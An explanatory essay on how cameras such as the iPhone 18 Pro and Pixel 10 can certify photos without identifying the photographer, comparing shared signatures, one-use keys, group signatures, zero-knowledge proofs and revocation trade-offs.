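In September 2026 Apple began selling a phone that can certify that its camera captured a scene without revealing to viewers whose phone it was. The feature, Apple Reference Image, works on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max and is separate from the C2PA standard. Apple (2026) sets out three requirements in a technical paper. First, the picture must faithfully show what the sensor captured. Second, the system must withstand tampering, and Apple must be able to revoke any fakes that get through. Third, an outside observer must not be able to tell whether two pictures came from the same device. Revocation and anonymity conflict, because revoking a compromised camera's pictures requires knowing which pictures it took.

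### From the sensor to a digital negative

The feature is off until the owner turns it on in the phone's settings. The owner also has to select Reference mode before taking the picture, because an ordinary photo lacks the data needed to authenticate it later, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came*. A photojournalist can plan for this, but somebody who grabs their phone after seeing a police officer hit a man probably can't.

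Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, writes that each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line, and that the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple certifies only the public key. According to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), Apple also records which sensor and which Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, belong to the same phone.

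In Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware can't change the pixels. It signs the raw pixel values before the phone's operating system receives them. The Secure Enclave signs the few details the sensor doesn't have, such as the focal length. This is meant to prevent the kind of failure Nikon had, when a camera signed a picture its sensor never captured. A forger who has taken over an iPhone's operating system could still swap in an AI image, but the image wouldn't match the sensor's signature.

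Apple doesn't trust the phone's clock either. The phone collects a signed token from Apple's time service every 15 minutes on average, and the latest one goes into the signed data with the pixels. Nobody could have had the token before Apple issued it, so the photo must be newer than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time. If the tokens date from 14:00 and 14:08, the phone took the photo between those times. An ordinary C2PA time-stamp sets only the later limit.

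When the phone is offline, the window in which the photo could have been taken gets wider. Suppose a government shuts down the mobile network at 9:00, a protester takes a photo at noon, and the phone reconnects at 22:00. The 13-hour window is narrow enough to disprove a claim that the photo is from last year, but not a claim that it was taken after the soldiers left at 15:00. Rechsteiner reports that if Apple can't verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the lower limit, because the feature didn't exist before then.

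The phone saves all this as a "digital negative" next to the ordinary photo, where it can stay indefinitely.

### Developing the negative on Apple's servers

Raw sensor data has to be processed into a viewable picture, because each pixel typically records only one color and software has to estimate the others from neighboring pixels. If the phone did this after the sensor signed the data, the finished picture would no longer match the signature, but if the phone signed the finished picture instead, a hacked phone could sign anything. Apple therefore moves the processing to Private Cloud Compute, servers it designed so that even its own staff can't see the data being processed.

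When the owner asks for a reference image, the phone uploads the negative. The servers check the sensor's signature and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network also scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor's output. The servers then turn the data into an ordinary JPEG with as little processing as possible, and Apple's signing service signs it. Every user's reference images carry the same Apple signature. The signature combines two signing methods, one meant to resist quantum computers, so that people can still check a picture decades from now.

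The owner now has two pictures. They can edit the ordinary one freely, but if they erase a bystander from it, the bystander is still in the reference image. A viewer who has both can see what changed, whereas a long C2PA history requires the viewer to trust that ten editing programs recorded their edits accurately. But the reference image creates a problem for anyone with a good reason to edit. If the film-maker in WITNESS's scenario blurs a worker's face, she can't publish the reference image as proof without showing the face.

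### What Apple learns and what the public sees

A month before the launch, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) and 9to5Mac described the feature's privacy notice, which appeared in a test version of iOS 27. The notice and Apple's paper together make it fairly clear who receives which data.

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The Private Cloud Compute servers | The raw picture, the sensor's signature, the time window and the sensor's unique identifiers |
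| Apple itself | Sensor data, a hash and the result of the check, but not the picture |
| Somebody who views the reference image | The picture, the time window and the signature that all users share |
| Somebody who receives the undeveloped negative | The uncropped picture and possibly unique hardware identifiers |

Suppose a woman publishes a reference image of a checkpoint anonymously and another of her daughter's birthday under her own name. Both carry Apple's signature, and nothing in the signatures connects them. If her camera had signed both with the same certificate, anyone could have matched the two images and identified her as the photographer of the checkpoint.

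The requests for time tokens don't reveal her location either. They go through a system called Oblivious HTTP, in which a relay receives the phone's internet address and an encrypted request that it can't read. The relay forwards the request without the address to the time service, which decrypts it. Viewers get some protection too, because their Apple devices check a picture without revealing to Apple which one they're looking at.

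The last row of the table carries a privacy risk. According to 9to5Mac, a user who shares a photo with the "All Photos Data" option, or copies an unauthenticated photo with its provenance to a computer, may pass on identifiers unique to the phone. Somebody who sends an editor the negative instead of the finished reference image could therefore reveal identifiers that the design was meant to hide.

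### One-use keys on the Pixel 10

Apple criticizes systems based on C2PA for tying a picture to a public identity, either a person's or a device's. The criticism is fair for a camera that signs everything with one certificate, but not for Google's Pixel 10, which uses each key only once. If the woman had used a Pixel 10, an outsider couldn't have matched the checkpoint photo to the birthday photo either.

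The two designs differ more in whom the photographer has to trust. Pixel photographers have to trust Google's certificate authority, which could link photos to a phone if it kept a list of which phone received which certificate. With Apple, the equivalent risk is a record linking reference images to sensors.

Lynch and Hanna describe a protected clock inside the Pixel that can time-stamp a picture offline. The clock gives an exact time, whereas Apple's system would give a window of several hours, but the time is reliable only if nobody has tampered with that phone.

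Google can reasonably leave signing on all the time because the signatures don't identify anyone to the public. If each signature carried a serial number, always-on signing would let people track millions of phone users through their photos.

### Group signatures and hidden certificates

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since at least 1991, when David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures. Suppose a news agency has five photographers. Each has their own private key, but one public key verifies all their signatures. A reader can confirm that one of the five signed a picture, but not which one. In the original version, a group manager can use another key to identify the signer if there is a dispute.

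As with the users of a camera app, a signer is harder to identify in a larger group, so a group of a million phones would hide the signer far better than a group of five photographers.

Other group signature schemes have no manager who can identify the signer. Security chips in many computers support one called direct anonymous attestation, which lets a computer prove that it contains a genuine chip without revealing which one. This seems close to what an anonymous camera needs, but no major camera or phone maker appears to use group signatures for photos.

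Microsoft researchers have a different method that works with certificates organizations already issue. In 2024, Christian Paquin, Guru-Vamsi Policharla and Greg Zaverucha published it as a research software library called Crescent. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a photographer whose digital press card contains her name, employee number and expiry date can prove that she holds an unexpired card from her agency without showing her name or number. Each proof looks different, so even the agency can't match two of them to the same card.

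Such a proof would suit the news agency that Paquin imagines. If a camera attached one to a photo's hash, readers would know that someone from the agency vouched for the photo, and the agency couldn't identify that person even under a court order. But Crescent is research software for digital credentials such as mobile driver's licenses, and C2PA's tools would need changes before they could accept its proofs in place of an ordinary certificate.

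### Proving an edit without showing the original

Zero-knowledge proofs could also help the film-maker who wants to blur a face. For example, a camera might sign a picture of only four pixels, with brightness values 10, 20, 30 and 40. The photographer crops the picture and publishes only 20 and 30, which no longer match the signature. She attaches a proof that she knows four values signed by this camera, and that the published picture is the second and third of them. A reader can check the proof without learning that the other two were 10 and 40.

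Similarly, a proof for a blur can show that every pixel outside a rectangle is unchanged and that the pixels inside are a blurred version of the originals. Readers then know that nobody added a weapon to the scene, and the worker's face stays hidden. With C2PA, they would have to trust that the editing program recorded the edit accurately.

These proofs have been hard to make because they require a lot of computing. PhotoProof, an early prototype built by Assa Naveh and Eran Tromer in 2016, could handle only very small images. VerITAS, described by Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh in 2024, can handle photos of about 30 megapixels. When the signer had as little computing power as a camera, making the proof took about 13 minutes and cost roughly 50 cents on rented servers. That is practical for a picture that might end up in court, but not for every photo a news agency sends out in a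 day.

A permitted edit can still mislead. If the workers threatened the managers first and the film-maker crops out that threat, the proof will correctly show that she only cropped the picture. Software can check that an edit is on an approved list, but a person has to judge whether it was fair.

| Design | Who could still link two photos from one camera | Use for photos in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
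| One certificate per camera | Anyone who has both files | On sale |
| One-use keys (Pixel 10) | The certificate authority, if it keeps the records | On sale |
| Shared signature (Apple) | Apple, at least to the extent that revocation requires | On sale |
| Group signature | The group manager, if the scheme has one | Research, though computer security chips support a variant |
| Hidden certificate (Crescent) | Nobody, from the signature alone | Research software |
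| Proof of permitted edits (VerITAS) | Anyone who could link the original signatures | Research prototype |

### Revoking a camera that nobody can identify

Suppose somebody extracts the private key from one iPhone's sensor and uses it to get three AI images through Apple's checks. The phone's previous owner had made 397 genuine reference images. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces passages from Apple's paper saying that Apple can revoke individual photos or every photo from one sensor. Revoking individual photos works only for the fakes that Apple knows about. Revoking every photo from the sensor invalidates all three fakes, but also removes the proof that the 397 genuine photos came from a camera.

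To do the second, Apple must have some way to determine which pictures came from that sensor. This might be a list, or a key that decrypts a hidden identifier in each file, and a court or government could demand that Apple use it. The design hides the link between two photos from the public, but somebody at Apple can still recover it in some form. Apple promises that it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer's identity, but this could mean only that the identity stays hidden from the public, not from Apple.

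Revocation can even reveal to the public which photos came from the same camera, depending on how a company announces it. If 400 pictures from around the world lose their status in the same minute, an observer may guess that one camera took them all. If one of them carries the owner's name, the observer can probably link the owner to the other 399. A company could avoid this by mixing several revocations together or spreading them over weeks, but fakes would then stay valid for longer.

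Group signatures have the same problem. In a 2004 scheme by Dan Boneh and Hovav Shacham, revoking a member means publishing a token that lets anyone recognize that member's signatures. This stops a thief who has copied the member's key, but it also links everything the member ever signed. Later schemes divide time into periods, so a token published in June doesn't expose signatures from May, but any fake the thief signed in May also stays valid.

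A system can also keep no link, so that nobody can force it to reveal one. But if a key leaks, the system can only revoke fakes one by one as it finds them or revoke the whole group, which is roughly what Nikon did. Perhaps the best compromise is to divide the power to link photos among several organizations, such as a press freedom group, a court, a university and two companies. If three of the five had to agree, no single organization could unmask a witness, or protect a forger by refusing to cooperate. Cryptographers know how to split a key this way, but it is harder to find five organizations that both a photographer in Iran and a judge in Ohio would trust.

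Gregory explains that Apple's fraud score measures how far a series of photos from one camera drifts from what Apple's sensors should produce, and that Apple can revoke all of that sensor's images if the drift is large enough. He thinks Apple can defend keeping the scoring model secret, since publishing it would help forgers. But the score is probabilistic, so it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose ten million people use the feature and Apple wrongly revokes the images from one sensor in 100,000 each year. Then 100 honest photographers a year would lose the proof for every reference image they have made. To appeal, they would probably have to tell Apple who they are.

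### Proving that somebody is a person

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that websites could ask only for proof that each account belongs to a real person, whereas South Korea wanted to know who was posting. Under their definition, an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The person can use it on many websites without the issuer or the websites being able to trace what they do.

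Suppose Ana gets a credential from a government office. It gives her the pseudonym X7 on a video site and Q2 on a news site. The two sites can't tell that X7 and Q2 are the same person, even if they compare records with each other and with the office. But Ana will always be X7 on the video site. If the site bans X7 for posting a fake video, she can't return under a new name. Nor can anyone run 10,000 accounts there without 10,000 people's credentials.

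A personhood credential doesn't authenticate a picture, because a real person can post an AI image and a newsroom's automated system can post a genuine photo. It could still be useful together with a device signature. A witness could post camera-certified photos under a lasting pseudonym and build a record that viewers can judge. The victim of the fake video would still get less than the Korean law was meant to provide, since the site could ban the person responsible but couldn't name them.

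The strongest objections concern the issuers. A government that issues the only accepted credential can refuse one to a refugee or a dissident, and websites may then treat anyone without one as a machine. The harm grows as more websites require the credential. Adler and colleagues discuss this danger and favor several issuers, but that weakens the limit on how many credentials one person can hold, since someone could get one from each issuer.

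People can also sell or rent their credentials. Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman studied Idena, a network that allowed each person one account, and found that a few operators had gained control of many accounts by paying their holders. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, already issues roughly this kind of credential to people who let it scan their eyes, but regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop collecting the scans. There is not yet a neutral public system of personhood credentials with many issuers.

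### Screens and clues in the picture

InfoQ reports that developers responding to Apple's paper soon asked what would happen if somebody photographed a screen. The sensor would still produce a valid signature, because it did record the light that reached it. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis checks for this, although specialist camera apps have done so for years.

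The time window could make the deception worse. If a forger displays a 2019 photo of a flood and photographs the screen today, the reference image will prove that an iPhone took the picture today. The old photo would then look more convincingly recent than it would without a signature. A viewer who doesn't understand the feature will take today's date as the date of the flood, without asking what was in front of the lens.

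Even when the signature is anonymous, the photo itself can identify the photographer. A photo from a third-floor window shows which building they were in, and perhaps which apartment. A reflection may show their face. No signature scheme can hide these clues, and a reference image prevents the photographer from cropping them out.

The sensor also leaves an invisible trace in the photo, because some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than their neighbors, in a pattern that differs between sensors. In 2006 Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan used this pattern to work out which of nine cameras had taken a picture. An investigator could take test photos with a suspect's phone, average them to isolate the pattern, and compare it with an anonymous image. They could also try photos from the suspect's social media page. Modern phones process photos so heavily that the comparison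 can be unreliable, but a reference image gets only basic processing, so it might preserve the pattern better unless Apple removes it. The photo might therefore still be linkable to a phone even though its signature is unlinkable.

### Depending on one company

The shared signature that protects photographers also concentrates the risk. When Nikon's signing failed, Sony's customers were not affected. But if somebody could make Apple's servers sign a false picture without leaving a trace, every reference image would come into doubt, because they all carry the same signature.

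Apple offers more evidence about its servers than most companies do. Outsiders can inspect the software that develops the negatives, and a tamper-evident public log records each version Apple runs. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over server setup. These measures make secret changes harder, but they don't rule out mistakes. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher describes finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned a $150,000 award.

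Apple also decides which photos keep their status. A government could tell Apple that a genuine photo of a massacre is a forgery and threaten to ban iPhone sales unless Apple revokes the photo's status. Apple might refuse, but viewers have no second authority to consult. With C2PA, they can at least choose a checking tool that uses a different trust list.

At launch, people also needed an Apple device with the 2026 software to view reference images, according to Rechsteiner. Apple has opened the viewing functions to other companies' apps, but only on its own operating systems, so readers who only have Android phones can't check the proof.

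### Honest people who still won't have a signature

The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 in the United States. Apple (2026) also restricted Reference Image in two large markets at launch. It was unavailable in China because of "regulatory requirements", and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them with the new phones. At that time, viewers could not judge the honesty of a photographer in Beijing or Berlin by the lack of a reference image.

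If 5% of genuine photos come from phones with the feature, and their owners use it for one photo in 20, then 0.25% of genuine photos have a reference image. That is about the same as the share of news photos that had Content Credentials in July 2026, so a viewer can learn as little from a missing reference image as from missing Content Credentials. This is true even though Apple's cryptography is much stronger than an ordinary camera's.

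Making signing private removes one honest reason for not signing. Suppose 30% of genuine photos come from people who already sign, 30% from people who could sign but fear exposure, and 40% from people whose phones can't sign. A missing signature should then raise a viewer's suspicion that a photo is fake from 10% to 14%. If an anonymous design persuades everyone who feared exposure to sign, it should raise that suspicion to 22% instead. Those new signers are much better off, because they can now prove that a camera took their photos without giving their names. People with older phones are worse off, because their photos draw more suspicion even though the photos haven't changed. A viewer who calls every unsigned photo fake would still be wrong almost four times out of five.

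As with Dye's company managers, silence stays ambiguous as long as many people have nothing they can disclose. Anonymous signing means fewer people stay silent out of fear, but a witness whose phone came out in 2021 still can't sign, and others can more easily ask why they didn't. An editor can fairly ask for the reference image if a photographer says they used Reference mode on an iPhone 18 Pro, but asking a stranger with an unknown phone for one mostly tests whether they could afford the camera.
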